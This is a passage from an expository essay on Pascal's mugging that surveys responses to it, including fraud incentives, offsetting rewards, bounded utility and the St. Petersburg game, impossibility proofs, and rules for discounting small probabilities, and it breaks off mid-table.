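The fact that frauds can name any number for free helps Pascal up to a point. They will tend to choose whatever number gets them paid, and the more of them choose it, the less credible it becomes. But the share of frauds who name a particular number cannot exceed 100%. Let g(x) be the share of genuine muggers who promise x days, and f(x) the share of frauds who do. The likelihood ratio is g(x)/f(x), so Pascal can refuse every offer only if

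x × g(x) < 10¹⁶ × f(x)

for every x that a genuine mugger might promise. Add up both sides over all x. The left side becomes the average promise of a genuine mugger, and the right side becomes 10¹⁶, because the shares f(x) add up to 1. The average genuine promise must therefore be less than 10¹⁶ days. If it is higher, there is some promise that Pascal should accept, whatever the frauds do.

For example, suppose half of genuine muggers promise 10 happy days, a quarter promise 100, an eighth promise 1,000, and so on. Only about one in eight million of them promises 10²³ days. But even if every fraud also promises 10²³ days, the offer is worth 10⁻¹⁶ × 2⁻²³ × 10²³, or about 1.2 happy days, so Pascal should pay.

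So the incentives of frauds are not enough to justify refusing every offer. Pascal must also believe that genuine offers of enormous rewards are sufficiently rare, which is a claim about how credence varies with the size of the promise. The leverage penalty that developed from Hanson's comment would be one reason to believe this.

### Rewards for refusing

Pascal might also receive the reward if he keeps his wallet. In Hiller and Hasan's dialogue, a mysterious stranger asks the mugger to imagine that another figure in the alley gives Pascal 1,000 quadrillion happy days for refusing the offer. The mugger calls this outlandish, but his own offer depends on Pascal taking outlandish possibilities seriously.

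If V is the value of the reward in happy days, Pascal's expected gain from paying is

V × [P(reward | pay) − P(reward | refuse)] − 1

If the two probabilities are equal, the reward doesn't affect the choice, and paying only costs him his wallet. Hiller and Hasan call this the "many muggers" defence, after the "many gods" objection to Pascal's wager. They say the mugger's trick is to draw attention to one remote possibility and not to the remote possibilities that favour refusing.

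On this view, Pascal should still take small probabilities into account in general. Driving his car has a slight chance of making the climate worse and a smaller chance of making it better, so the two do not cancel out. If he fears that the mugger will knock him out, he should step back, because that makes the blow less likely at every moment.

The defence works only if other possible benefactors would reward Pascal for refusing this mugger, and with the right probability. A commenter under Yudkowsky's post compared the many gods to a room full of gaming tables. If choosing 1 at your table wins a lottery ticket and choosing 0 wins nothing, you should choose 1, however many other tables there are.

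Yudkowsky had already raised this difficulty in his post, arguing that if the probabilities do not cancel exactly, the tiny differences between them will dominate the decision. If the chance of the reward is 10⁻¹⁶ when Pascal pays and 1% lower when he refuses, the difference is 10⁻¹⁸, and paying breaks even at a promise of 10¹⁸ days. For a promise a million times larger, an imbalance of one part in a hundred million is enough. A commenter objected that the difference might equally favour refusing. Yudkowsky replied, "Let the differential be negative. Same problem," because a difference that nobody can detect would still determine the decision.

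Hiller and Hasan answer that some of these possibilities may be objectively likelier than others, but that Pascal, from his own position, has no reason to give one side more expected value than the other. They accept that perhaps he should take the offer if the two sides were not equal.

This appeal to symmetry is weaker than it looks. Someone who knows nothing that distinguishes heads from tails can reasonably give them the same probability. Pascal, however, can distinguish paying from refusing, because a man has just told him that paying brings the reward. Hiller and Hasan think this testimony should not raise Pascal's credence in what the man says, because the request makes the powers less likely. But the offer can make the powers less likely while making the bargain more likely.

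In the earlier figures, one in a million beings with powers asks for wallets. Suppose that half of those who ask would reward payment, and that none would reward it without having asked. The chance that the man has powers and would exchange a vast reward for a wallet is then 5 × 10⁻²³ before he speaks and 5 × 10⁻²⁰ after he asks. The request makes the bargain a thousand times more likely, even though it makes the powers a thousand times less likely.

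Pascal can restore the balance by supposing that the other half are testing him and would reward a refusal, like the "Professor God" in Yudkowsky's post who admits only atheists to heaven. But this works only if the halves are exactly equal. If 51% reward payment and 49% reward refusal, any promise above 5 × 10²⁰ days is worth more than the wallet. If the percentages are the other way round, a large enough promise would make it right to refuse even if refusing meant losing his house. Pascal has no evidence about which is true. There are also more ordinary reasons to expect an imbalance, such as the chance, mentioned by a commenter on *Alternate approaches to Pascal's Mugging*, that another mugger is just around the corner and will offer far more for the same five dollars.

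The imbalance is a problem for the mugger as well. Another commenter in that thread pointed out that a shift of one in a googolplex can decide the matter only if the probabilities were already balanced that finely before the mugger spoke. If they were not, a larger difference already determined what Pascal should do, and the mugger's few words may not be enough to reverse it. Pascal can deny that the mugger's multiplication shows he should pay, because it leaves out everything that might happen if he refuses. But unless the two sides match exactly, he cannot conclude that he should keep the wallet under expected utility theory.

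## Bounded utility

The mugger can overcome any fixed doubt about his honesty by promising more days, provided that the extra days keep adding utility. If Pascal's utility function has a ceiling, extra days eventually add almost no utility. Pascal is then justified in refusing every offer if his credence that the mugger will keep his promise is small enough, even if that credence does not fall as the promise grows.

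### A ceiling and a floor

A bounded utility function has a ceiling, which limits how much a promise can be worth, and a floor, which limits how much a threat can matter.

The following function has a ceiling of K:

u(x) = K × (1 − e^(−x/K))

Let x be the number of happy days Pascal gains, and let K be 10⁶. Small rewards are then worth about one util per day, so 1,000 days are worth 999.5 utils. A million days (about 2,700 years) are worth 632,000 utils, and ten million are worth 999,955. No number of days is worth more than a million utils.

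If the mugger keeps his promise of 10¹⁸ days of happiness, Pascal gains practically a million utils, and he would gain no more from 10¹⁰⁰ days. At a credence of 10⁻¹⁶, either offer is worth 10⁻¹⁰ utils, or about nine millionths of a second of happiness.

Pascal should still accept some offers from people he finds more credible:

| Pascal's credence | Smallest promise worth one happy day |
|---|---|
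| 1 in 1,000 | about 1,001 days |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 105,000 days |
| 1 in 500,000 | about 693,000 days |
| 1 in 900,000 | about 2.3 million days |
| below about 1 in a million | none |

If the mugger asks for something worth c utils and no reward can add more than K utils, Pascal should refuse every offer when his credence is below c/K.

A ceiling on utility does not help against threats. If we use negative numbers in the same formula to represent days of misery, utility falls faster and faster as the days increase. At a credence of 10⁻¹⁶, a threat of 23 million miserable days is enough to make this agent hand over the wallet, while an agent who counts every day equally would hold out until the threat reached 10¹⁶ days. An agent needs a floor as well to resist Yudkowsky's stranger, who threatens instead of promising. One way to set a floor is to give x days of misery the utility −K ×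 (1 − e^(−x/K)).

### Unbounded value, bounded utility

Utility can be bounded even if value is not, so Pascal can have bounded utility and still hold that every happy day is equally good. If value were bounded too, the quadrillionth happy day would make a life hardly any better, which is difficult to believe if that day is just as pleasant as the first. The formula always ranks more days above fewer, so when nothing is uncertain he makes the same choices as someone with unbounded utility.

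The difference affects which gambles he accepts. If K is 10⁶, he would rather have three million days for certain than a 95% chance of 10¹⁸ days and a 5% chance of none. Bostrom's Pascal, who rejects risk aversion, would have to hold that value itself has a limit.

Showing that value has no limit therefore does not show that utility is unbounded. But Pascal needs a further argument to show that everyone's utility ought to be bounded.

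### The St. Petersburg game

Lehmann's *Nonstandard numbers for qualitative decision making* attributes an intuitive argument for bounded utility to the economist Robert Aumann. If utility is unbounded, then for any probability, however small, some prize is so good that you should give up a long and happy life for that chance of winning it, even if losing means immediate death. Aumann found this very unreasonable.

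Russell and Isaacs (2020), in *Infinite Prospects*, distrust such intuitions because people are bad at judging large numbers. They cite an experiment in which one group would pay no more to save 20,000 birds than another group would to save 2,000. They also argue that even if real people have bounded utilities, a possible person could have unbounded ones, and defenders of bounded utility would still have to show that this person is irrational.

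A better argument starts from the St. Petersburg game, which Nicolaus Bernoulli invented in the early eighteenth century. Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. If the first heads comes on toss n, the player wins 2ⁿ ducats. The expected winnings are

(1/2 × 2) + (1/4 × 4) + (1/8 × 8) + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

which grows without limit, so a player who maximises expected money should pay any price for a ticket. Daniel Bernoulli's answer was the declining utility of money. If the utility of a sum is its natural logarithm and the player owns nothing else, the game's expected utility is 2 × ln 2, which is the utility of 4 ducats.

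In 1934 the mathematician Karl Menger pointed out that larger prizes bring the problem back. If the prize for a first heads on toss n is e raised to the power 2ⁿ, the first four prizes are about 7, 55, 3,000 and 9 million ducats. Their logarithms are 2, 4, 8 and 16, so every term in the expected utility sum is 1 again.

The same method produces a game with infinite expected utility for any utility function without a ceiling. For each n, some prize has a utility of at least 2ⁿ, and the game can offer that prize if the first heads comes on toss n. If utility has a ceiling, the method fails because no prize has a utility of 2ⁿ once n is large enough. For an agent with K = 10⁶, the original game with happy days as prizes is worth only about 20 days.

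Menger concluded that utility must be bounded, because "no normal person will risk a large amount or even his fortune" on the modified game. *The time resolution of the St. Petersburg paradox* (2010) replies that, for a player with logarithmic utility, the loss from buying a ticket also grows without limit as the price approaches everything he owns, so he should not stake his whole fortune. But he would still be willing to give up anything less, including the wallet the mugger asks for.

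### Which axioms imply a bound

Menger relied on what normal people would do. Others have derived a bound from axioms about rational preference. *Relative Net Utility and the Saint Petersburg Paradox* (2019) cites such a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow, who proved in 1970 that any utility function meeting the conditions of his expected utility theorem has a ceiling and a floor. Whether a set of axioms implies a bound depends largely on which gambles the axioms cover.

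John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory is the usual starting point. Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, states its four axioms:

- Completeness: for any two gambles, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
- Independence: if X is better than Y, then a chance of X with Z as the alternative is better than the same chance of Y with Z as the alternative.
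- Continuity: if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, then some mixture of X and Z is better than Y, and another is worse than Y.

These axioms do not imply that utility is bounded if they are applied only to gambles with finitely many possible outcomes. Every such gamble has a finite expected utility, even if utility is unbounded. The mugger's offer has only two outcomes, so Pascal can hand over his wallet without violating any of the axioms.

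The result changes if the axioms also cover Menger's game. Continuity then requires that some chance of playing the game, with nothing otherwise, be too small to be worth giving up a hundred happy days. But if utility is unbounded, even a one in a googol chance of playing has infinite expected utility, so no chance is too small.

The statistician Leonard Savage's theory, published in 1954, covers such gambles from the start. An act in his theory assigns an outcome to every possible state of the world, and it can have infinitely many different outcomes. Peter Fishburn published a proof in 1970 that Savage's axioms imply bounded utility. The main idea is as follows:

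1. Suppose that utility has no ceiling. Then the agent can consider an act f with the structure of Menger's game, and must prefer it to every single outcome.
2. Let g be the same as f except that it pays a better prize if the first toss lands heads. The agent must prefer g to f, because g is better in one case and equally good in all the others.
3. Savage's last axiom says that if you prefer one act to every outcome that a second act could produce, you must not prefer the second act to the first. The agent prefers f to every outcome of g, so he must not prefer g to f.

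The second and third steps contradict each other, so utility must have a ceiling. A parallel argument with ever worse outcomes shows that it must have a floor.

*Utility need not be bounded*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, accepts the proof but calls the result a flaw in Savage's system. It follows the physicist E. T. Jaynes's advice to examine the limiting process behind any infinity that causes trouble. The essay proposes weaker axioms. Every agent who satisfies Savage's axioms also satisfies these, and so do some agents with unbounded utility.

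Another way to keep unbounded utility is to restrict the agent's beliefs. A comment in the LessWrong thread *impossibility results for unbounded utilities* argues that most of the trouble comes from utilities with no finite expectation under the agent's probabilities. If extremely good and bad events are sufficiently unlikely, the expected utility sums converge. The agent can mix finitely many such beliefs, or update on new evidence, and these sums will still converge.

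This proposal again raises the epistemic question of how fast credence should fall. It also requires the agent to be certain that nobody will honour Menger's game, because any positive credence that someone will makes the expected utility of a ticket infinite.

### An impossibility proof

Russell and Isaacs give an argument that doesn't assume utilities are numbers. They imagine a woman named Lin who values each dollar equally and prefers one gamble to another if it is sure to turn out at least as well and might turn out better.

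Lin considers a ticket for the St. Petersburg game with dollars as prizes. If the game stopped after n tosses and paid nothing when none landed heads, it would be worth n dollars to her. The full game is better than every such shortened game, so the ticket is worth more than any finite sum. But anything worth more than every finite sum, such as true love, is also worth more than the ticket, because the ticket always pays a finite sum. So nothing she could have for certain is exactly as good as the ticket.

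This is a problem for theories that use unusual infinite numbers as utilities. Chen and Rubio's *Surreal Decisions* (2021) shows why one might want such numbers. Suppose two coin tosses each pay infinite utility on heads, but on tails the first pays nothing and the second pays 10,000. Ordinary infinity gives both the same expected utility, although the second is clearly better. Finer infinite numbers can distinguish them, but Russell and Isaacs's argument shows that no number can represent the value of Lin's ticket.

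Their main proof uses a principle called Countable Independence. Imagine two lotteries that give out prizes with the same list of probabilities, which may be infinitely long. If every prize in the second lottery is at least as good as the corresponding prize in the first, then the second lottery is at least as good. If one of those prizes is also better and has a positive probability, the second lottery is better. The prizes can themselves be gambles. The proof then has four steps:

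1. If utility is unbounded, some game G is better than every prize it can pay.
2. Replace each prize in G with a fresh ticket for G. Every replacement is an improvement, so by Countable Independence the new lottery is better than G.
3. The new lottery gives the player a ticket for G however the coin lands. It is therefore equivalent to G.
4. So G is better than itself, which is impossible.

A defender of unbounded utility has to reject Countable Independence or a background assumption such as completeness. Russell and Isaacs argue that rejecting Countable Independence is a problem for anyone who accepts von Neumann and Morgenstern's Independence axiom, the same principle for finite lists, because some of the best reasons for the finite version support the infinite version equally well.

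One of these reasons concerns advice. Suppose Lin holds ticket A and could swap it for ticket B, which depends on a different coin. A friend who shares her beliefs and values learns what A will pay, but may tell her only whether to swap. Whatever the amount, he will tell her to swap, because an unplayed ticket is worth more to her than any finite sum. For the same reason, a friend who instead learns what B will pay will always tell her to keep A. She can predict both pieces of advice before anyone tosses a coin, but she cannot follow both. Such preferences also leave her open to exploitation.

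The proof does not quite show that utility must be bounded. Russell (2020), in *Non-Archimedean Preferences Over Countable Lotteries*, proved that preferences satisfying Countable Independence can always be represented by sequences of bounded numbers. The sequences are ordered like words in a dictionary, by the first place where they differ. Russell and Isaacs give the example of Maggie, who considers a trip to the aquarium infinitely better than a trip to the park. She satisfies Countable Independence, but she would give up a guaranteed trip to the park for even the smallest chance of the aquarium. A mugger who promises her the aquarium can therefore succeed if she has any positive credence that he will deliver.

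Bostrom's Pascal is harder to exploit in this way, because the mugger offers him only more happy days. Some number of days could be infinitely better than one only if, at some point, a single extra day turned a finitely better reward into an infinitely better one. If no extra day does this, Countable Independence puts a limit on how many times better than one day any number of days can be.

### Keeping utility unbounded

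Bounding utility causes problems in ordinary finite cases, so some philosophers look for another solution. Ord (2025), in *Evaluating the Infinite*, objects that if utility is bounded, we can't hold that an extra happy life adds the same amount of value however many others there are. He thinks it would be rash to give up such a belief over problems with infinite sums, since better mathematics might solve them.

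Ord uses hyperreal numbers, which include infinite numbers that follow the ordinary rules of arithmetic. If ω is one of these infinite numbers, 2ω is twice as large and ω − 1 is one less. To value the St. Petersburg game, he adds up the contributions of prizes from the smallest to the largest. The total for all prizes up to size N is log₂ N, rounded down. Replacing N with ω gives the whole game an expected utility of log₂ ω, rounded down. This is infinite, but a 50% chance of playing is worth half as much as playing for certain, which solves one of the problems with ordinary infinity.

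The method violates several other principles. Continuity fails because any ordinary chance of a prize worth ω beats a ticket for the game. A player should also be willing to swap something worth log₂ ω for a ticket, even though he knows he will win a finite prize and regret the swap. Some infinite sums have no definite value without an arbitrary choice between versions of the hyperreals, so one must either make that choice or accept that the theory cannot rank some pairs of options. The order of addition also matters, because adding up the St. Petersburg game toss by toss gives ω instead of the much smaller log₂ ω.

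Under Ord's theory, Pascal should still hand over his wallet, because a tiny chance of a sufficiently good outcome is worth taking. Ord guesses that the solution lies in limits on how demanding morality can be, so that people may sometimes choose an option that is not the best. This could excuse someone who declines to sacrifice himself for others, but it is less clear how it would excuse Bostrom's Pascal, who is choosing between rewards for himself.

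Zachary Goodsell argued in *Decision Theory Unbound* (2024) that unbounded utility in ethics is compatible with an attractive decision theory. Russell and Isaacs proved that such a theory must reject Countable Independence if it covers games like St. Petersburg and ranks all gambles completely and transitively. A defender can reasonably reply that principles that work for finite lists often fail for infinite ones. Russell and Isaacs themselves think it is reasonable to be suspicious of Countable Independence.

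### How high the ceiling should be

If Pascal accepts a ceiling, the mugger can accuse him of choosing it to get the answer he wants, much as Hiller and Hasan's mugger complained when Pascal changed his formula for credence. The accusation has some force, because Pascal decides which muggers to refuse when he chooses a ceiling. With a ceiling of a million utils, for example, he will not give up one happy day for less than about a one in a million chance of anything.

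Pascal can answer that every utility function reflects someone's attitude to risk, and that nobody asks Bernoulli's pauper to derive his caution from first principles. The proofs also give him a reason to have some ceiling that has nothing to do with muggers, but they don't determine how high it should be. Menger's game has a finite value whether the ceiling is 10⁶ or 10¹⁰⁰, but at a credence of 10⁻¹⁶ only the lower ceiling justifies keeping the wallet.

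Kosonen describes a case in which Satan repeatedly offers Pascal a coin toss on behalf of humanity. Heads brings bliss on distant planets, and tails brings fifty years of torture for everyone on Earth. Pascal can accept up to 20 million tosses, but the chance that the coin will ever land heads is one in a googolplex. He accepts because Satan promises a thousand googolplex happy planets. Kosonen notes that this could happen even if Pascal's utilities were bounded, as long as the upper bound was very high and the lower bound very low.

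A low ceiling causes trouble for people who care about others. Suppose you apply the formula to the total number of happy days your action gives everyone, and a saved life contains 30,000 happy days. With K at 10⁶, saving all eight billion people alive is worth only about 34 times as much as saving one. With K at 10¹⁶, it is worth nearly eight billion times as much. Even with this higher ceiling, the best possible promise is worth no more than 1 util at Pascal's credence.

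But humanity may have a long future. If ten billion people live in each century for a billion years, they will live about 3 × 10²¹ days in total. Valuing those days roughly in proportion to their number requires a utility ceiling of about 10²². At a credence of 10⁻¹⁶, a mugger's offer could then be worth up to a million utils in expectation, and the earlier promise of 10¹⁸ days would again be worth about 100.

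This person can still refuse if she also has epistemic reasons to. If the mugger's strange request and his failure to demonstrate his powers reduce her credence to 10⁻²², even the best promise is worth at most 1 util, and the mugger cannot raise that limit by promising more.

### Choices near the limits

Someone whose utility is close to the ceiling makes strange choices, however high the ceiling is. Suppose Pascal's K is 10⁶ and he is certain to receive 30 million happy days, or about 82,000 years. He can exchange them for a gamble that pays 10¹⁸ days but has a one in ten trillion chance of leaving him with nothing. He should refuse according to the formula, although the gamble would almost certainly give him a life more than 30 billion times as long.

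Near the lower bound of his utility, the same attitude makes him reckless. If he faces 30 million days of misery, he should exchange them for 10¹⁸ days of misery with a one in ten trillion chance of escape. So bounded utility protects him from muggers in ordinary circumstances, but not from every bad bargain that offers a tiny chance of something better.

Russell and Isaacs discuss a similar objection from the philosopher Vann McGee. If utility is bounded, then at some point in the future a thousand years of bliss must be worth less than a Snickers bar today. If the bar is worth a thousandth of a happy day, this point comes after about 53,000 years of happy life. McGee found it hard to believe that being rational could require such indifference to one's own distant future.

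Pascal can reply that his preferences concern whole lives and that he has no duty to add up their parts. Russell and Isaacs agree that McGee's argument assumes that the bar adds the same utility whatever happens later. They are more troubled by the case of Methuselah, which avoids this assumption. Methuselah says he would give up a certain dollar for any chance of living longer, however small, if it offered enough extra years. This preference seems sensible, but it requires unbounded utility unless some finite lifespan is infinitely better to him than a dollar.

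The mugger exploits the same preference that Methuselah has. Someone who finds it reasonable to give up a dollar for a tiny chance of a long enough life has little reason to be shocked when Pascal gives up 10 livres. Russell and Isaacs admit they are not sure what to think.

### Better for no one and worse for some

Kosonen raises a different objection. She shows that if the value of an outcome is the sum of its value for each person, theories with bounded utility sometimes recommend a gamble that is better for no one and worse for some.

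Suppose that you must choose between two plans for Ann and Ben, and that you apply the formula with K at 10⁶ to the total number of happy days they gain. You will toss a coin once:

| | Heads | Tails | Your expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan 1 | Ann and Ben each gain 1,000,000 days | Neither gains anything | about 432,000 |
| Plan 2 | Ann gains 990,000 days | Ben gains 990,000 days | about 628,000 |

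Each person has a 50% chance of a million days under the first plan and a 50% chance of only 990,000 under the second, so both would prefer the first, whatever their attitude to risk. You choose the second because it guarantees a large total.

One defence of this choice is that it matters whether anyone benefits at all, and only the second plan guarantees that someone does. The conflict also disappears when the stakes are far below the ceiling. With rewards of 100 and 99 days, for example, the formula would favour the first plan. But anyone who thinks that only Ann's and Ben's interests matter will struggle to explain why they should receive a plan that is worse for both.

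People with unbounded utility have a related problem. *Tiny probabilities of great value*, an essay on utilitarianism.net, compares a St. Petersburg game that creates 2ⁿ happy lives with a worse game that creates one fewer life in every case. The first game is clearly better on any one planet, so it seems playing it on two planets must be better than playing the worse game on both.

The essay then links the games in a particular way. Someone tosses a dime until it lands heads, and both copies of the better game depend on that dime. A single toss of a penny decides which planet gets only one life from the worse game. The other planet gets twice what the better game would pay, minus one:

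| First heads on the dime | Better game on both planets | Worse game on both planets |
|---|---|---|
| Toss 1 | 2 + 2 = 4 | 1 + 3 = 4 |
| Toss 2 | 4 + 4 = 8 | 1 + 7 = 8 |
| Toss 3 | 8 + 8 = 16 | 1 + 15 = 16 |

On each planet, the worse game still has a 1/2 chance of creating one life, a 1/4 chance of creating three, and so on. Yet the totals are the same however the coins land. Someone who adds up lives without a limit must therefore deny either that the better game is better on one planet or that improving the gamble on each planet improves the whole. This conflict arises only because the games have infinitely many possible prizes, whereas with bounded utility a single coin toss can produce the conflict over Ann and Ben.

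## Ignoring small or outlandish possibilities

Pascal can also refuse without limiting his utilities. If a one in 10 quadrillion chance is too small to matter, he can treat it as zero, and then no number of promised days makes the offer worth accepting.

### From Bernoulli's remark to a rule

Nicolaus Bernoulli, who invented the St. Petersburg game, also suggested this response to it. He wrote that cases with a very small probability "must be neglected and counted for nulls", however much they add to the expected winnings.

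Kosonen collects three proposals for how small a probability must be before it can be ignored. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon chose 1 in 10,000, his estimate of a 56-year-old man's chance of dying within 24 hours, a risk that reasonable people ignore. The mathematician Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768, the difference between the daily risks of death at ages 47 and 37. In 2019, the philosopher Bradley Monton wrote that he was willing to ignore the chance of 50 tails in a row, which puts his threshold at about 1 in 2 quadrillion. The St. Petersburg game is worth about 13 ducats with Buffon's threshold and about 50 with Monton's.

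Pascal's credence of one in 10 quadrillion is below all three thresholds, but it is only about five times smaller than Monton's.

Monton argues that one must ignore probabilities below a threshold, which each person may choose, so Pascal makes a mistake if he pays the mugger. Nick Smith argued in 2014 only that one may ignore them. Smith wanted to assign a value to games with infinitely many possible prizes, and he holds that the threshold might not apply to gambles with finitely many outcomes. The mugger's offer has only two outcomes, so Smith's view may not help Pascal.

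The simplest version of the rule removes every outcome whose probability is below a threshold t, then rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1:

EUₜ(act) = Σ P(o) × U(o) / Σ P(o), counting only outcomes o with P(o) ≥ t

If Pascal pays, the only outcome left is the loss of his wallet, so paying is worth −1 and refusing is worth 0.

Discounting small probabilities is normally an evaluative reason to refuse, but Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* defends it on epistemic grounds, arguing that evidence is often too coarse to determine a very small probability. This argument would not justify ignoring the chance of a fair coin landing tails 50 times in a row, because we can calculate that probability exactly.

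### What counts as one possibility

A disaster with a 1 in 100 chance of happening this century has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening in a given year, and about a 1 in 5 billion chance in a given minute. Someone using Buffon's threshold would take it seriously when planning for the century and ignore it when planning for the next minute, although the danger is the same. So nobody can apply the rule without first deciding how to divide up the possibilities.

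Outcomes raise the same problem. If Pascal describes them in enough detail, down to the position of every cobblestone in the alley, each one has a probability below t and he has to ignore them all. Kosonen proposes treating two outcomes as the same unless the agent prefers one of them. This usually works, but fails for a dart that could land on any point of a board where every point carries a different prize. The chance of hitting any exact point is zero, so a lower threshold would not help.

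The rule can also favour an option that is never better than the alternative and sometimes worse. Suppose t is 3%, and a ticket gives a 50% chance of $10, a 1% chance of $100, and otherwise nothing. An improved ticket moves one percentage point of probability from the $10 prize to the $100 prize. Its chance of $100 is 2%, which is still below t, so the agent ignores that prize in both tickets. The agent therefore values the original at $5.05 and the improved ticket at $5.00.

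A better version ranks the outcomes from worst to best and ignores those at the two ends. An outcome counts only if the probability of something at least as good is t or more, and the probability of something at least as bad is also t or more. Kosonen calls this Tail Discounting. It avoids the dartboard problem, and if the ignored outcomes are used to break ties, it ranks the improved ticket higher.

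However, someone who uses Tail Discounting might still pay the mugger. If Pascal thinks he has a reasonable chance of going to Heaven, as the historical Pascal would have, then 10¹⁸ happy days are not at the extreme end of what might happen to him, so Tail Discounting does not let him ignore the tiny chance that the mugger will provide them. He can avoid this problem by considering only how much an act would add to what he would have had anyway.

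Risks can also be spread over many people. In another of Kosonen's cases, a man fires into the air at a crowded celebration. Everyone enjoys a few seconds of excitement, and each person's chance of being hit is negligible, but the bullet will probably hit someone. A discounter who considers each person separately would approve of the shot. In *Against the De Minimis Principle*, Stefánsson and Lundgren (2020) argue that any threshold for ignoring small risks either leads people to ignore risks that matter, even the certain death of a person, or is unusable for ordinary people with limited information.

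### Isaacs's objection

In 2016 Yoaav Isaacs objected that people who ignore small probabilities will, as Kaczmarek summarises it, accept arbitrarily high risks for arbitrarily little reward. Some invented figures show how:

1. An agent ignores probabilities below one in a million.
2. Each press of a button pays a cent and carries a one in two million chance of death.
3. The agent ignores the risk and presses. The same reasoning applies to the next press, and the one after.
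4. After ten million presses the agent would have earned $100,000, but the chance of surviving that long is less than 1%.

Smith and Monton reply that one should evaluate similar choices together. The chance of dying at some point in the series is far above the threshold, so the agent should not start. *Some thoughts on fanaticism*, a forum post, applies the same idea to seatbelts. The risk of dying on a single drive is tiny, but the lifetime odds of dying in a car crash are about 1 in 100, so it makes sense to adopt a policy of wearing a seatbelt.

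The reply is natural for buttons and seatbelts, but it weakens Pascal's case against the mugger. Suppose Pascal expects to meet ten muggers in his life, each with an independent one in 10 quadrillion chance of being genuine. The chance that at least one is genuine is about one in a quadrillion, which is above Monton's threshold. If he evaluates the ten offers together, he can no longer ignore the reward, and he should pay all ten. To keep refusing, he needs a higher threshold or a reason to treat the muggers separately.

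### Cibinel's dilemma

Cibinel (2023), in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting*, starts from gambles, such as the dartboard, in which every outcome is improbable but none should intuitively be ignored. A discounter needs a procedure for telling these gambles apart from the mugging. Cibinel argues that every such procedure either gives verdicts as fanatical as those of expected utility theory or produces circular preferences.

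Kosonen has an example of a circle. A machine picks a number from 1 to 100, and the agent ignores any case with a probability below 2%:

| Ticket | Number 1 | Number 2 | Numbers 3 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1,000 | $1,000 | nothing |
| B | $10 | $10 | $10 |
| C | $1,000 | $1 | $1 |

The agent compares two tickets at a time and groups together the numbers that give the same pair of prizes.

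1. Between A and B, numbers 1 and 2 form a single case with a probability of 2%, so it counts. A is worth $20 and B $10, so the agent prefers A.
2. Between B and C, number 1 is a case on its own, with a probability of 1%. The agent ignores it and prefers B, which pays $10 instead of $1.
3. Between C and A, numbers 1 and 2 are separate cases of 1% each. The agent ignores both and prefers C, which pays $1 instead of nothing.

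If the agent compares all three tickets at once, it chooses B and avoids the circle here. But it would choose A if only A and B were on offer, so adding C, which it doesn't choose, changes which of the other two it prefers.

Comparing each ticket with doing nothing, and adding up the chances of gaining at least a given amount, gives every ticket a single value and so avoids the circle. But a ticket's value can then drop sharply at the threshold below which chances are ignored. Suppose one ticket has a 2% chance of $10 billion, which just meets the threshold, and another has a chance of the same prize that is smaller by one in 10 quadrillion. An agent who follows this method values the first ticket at $200 million and the second at nothing, and would pay almost $200 million to swap the second for the first, even though the difference between their chances is as small as Pascal's credence in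 the mugger.

Kosonen mentions the reply that the threshold may be vague. Cibinel argues that thresholds that vary with the context lead back to one side of the dilemma or the other. The sharp jump is probably easier for Pascal to accept than the circle. It makes him care too much about tiny differences near the threshold, but the mugger's offer of one chance in 10 quadrillion is far below any threshold like Buffon's.

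### A money pump

A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves the agent paying for something he could have had for free. Kosonen takes the structure of her pump for discounters from the philosopher Johan Gustafsson. She uses an unrealistically high threshold of 2% to keep the figures simple.

1. The agent holds a ticket that pays $1 with a probability of 98%. Otherwise it turns into a coin toss between winning $1 and losing $1 million.
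2. If the ticket turns into the coin toss, the agent may cancel the toss and get nothing. He knows that he would cancel, because a 50% chance of losing $1 million is far too large to ignore.
3. Keeping the ticket therefore gives him a 98% chance of $1, which is worth 98 cents.
4. Someone offers to exchange the ticket, for half a cent, for one that is identical except that he cannot cancel the toss. The overall chance of losing $1 million is now only 1%, so he ignores it. He counts a 99% chance of $1, worth 98.5 cents after the fee.
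5. He pays. He could have had the same chances for free by keeping the original ticket and not cancelling.

He has paid to remove his own protection against losing $1 million. The loss could be of any size without changing his decision.

One reply is that he should plan not to cancel and stick to that plan. This saves the half cent, but it means accepting an even chance of losing $1 million when he could walk away without losing anything. Kosonen thinks no reasonable view recommends this, even to someone who keeps his plans.

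The discounter does better to compare every option with the ticket he already holds. Cancelling the toss would then bring a 1% chance of avoiding the million-dollar loss and a 1% chance of giving up $1. He ignores both, breaks the tie by ordinary expected utility, and declines the trade. But Kosonen points out that the problem returns if he does not start with the ticket and someone offers it to him.

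He could also insist that a 1% risk is negligible for him, so calling the exchange irrational begs the question. That reply is consistent, but it will not persuade anyone who already doubted the rule. A realistic threshold makes the scenario much less likely without changing its structure. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* finds a compelling money pump against violations of Independence, the axiom at stake here. For Continuity, which the sharp jump at the threshold violates, it finds only an argument that is almost a money pump.

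### Magic and snow

A threshold also treats ordinary long shots and magic alike. In Kaczmarek's Mugger case, the offer comes from a shifty man with a magic spell, and in Moonshot it comes from a warlord who will release the children's medicine if it snows in Los Angeles. Kaczmarek stipulates that the two offers have the same expected value, so someone who wants to refuse the man's offer and accept the warlord's needs a distinction that does not depend on probability alone.

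Kaczmarek's first proposal is that one may ignore outcomes that are far enough from one's model of the world, meaning one's best understanding of its laws and history. The distance depends on how much of that model would have to change if the outcome occurred. Ten heads in a row are improbable, but they fit with how coins normally behave. If invisible goblins rather than gravity pulled objects to the ground, rockets would still need fuel and bees would still pollinate flowers, but we would be deeply mistaken about the laws of nature.

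This proposal runs into a problem when the physics is disputed. Suppose you are undecided between string theory and loop quantum gravity, two rival theories of quantum gravity. You have built a device that will destroy the world if string theory is true and do nothing if loop quantum gravity is true. Kaczmarek sets the distance of the disaster at 1 on string theory and 100 on loop quantum gravity, which averages to 50.5. If a distance of 50.5 is enough for a possibility to be ignored, you may switch on the device despite a 50% chance of ending the world.

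Averaging distances can also favour the least likely event. Suppose three models place three possible events at these distances, and you may ignore anything beyond 100:

| Model | Your credence in it | Event 1 | Event 2 | Event 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 49% | 1 | 100 | 200 |
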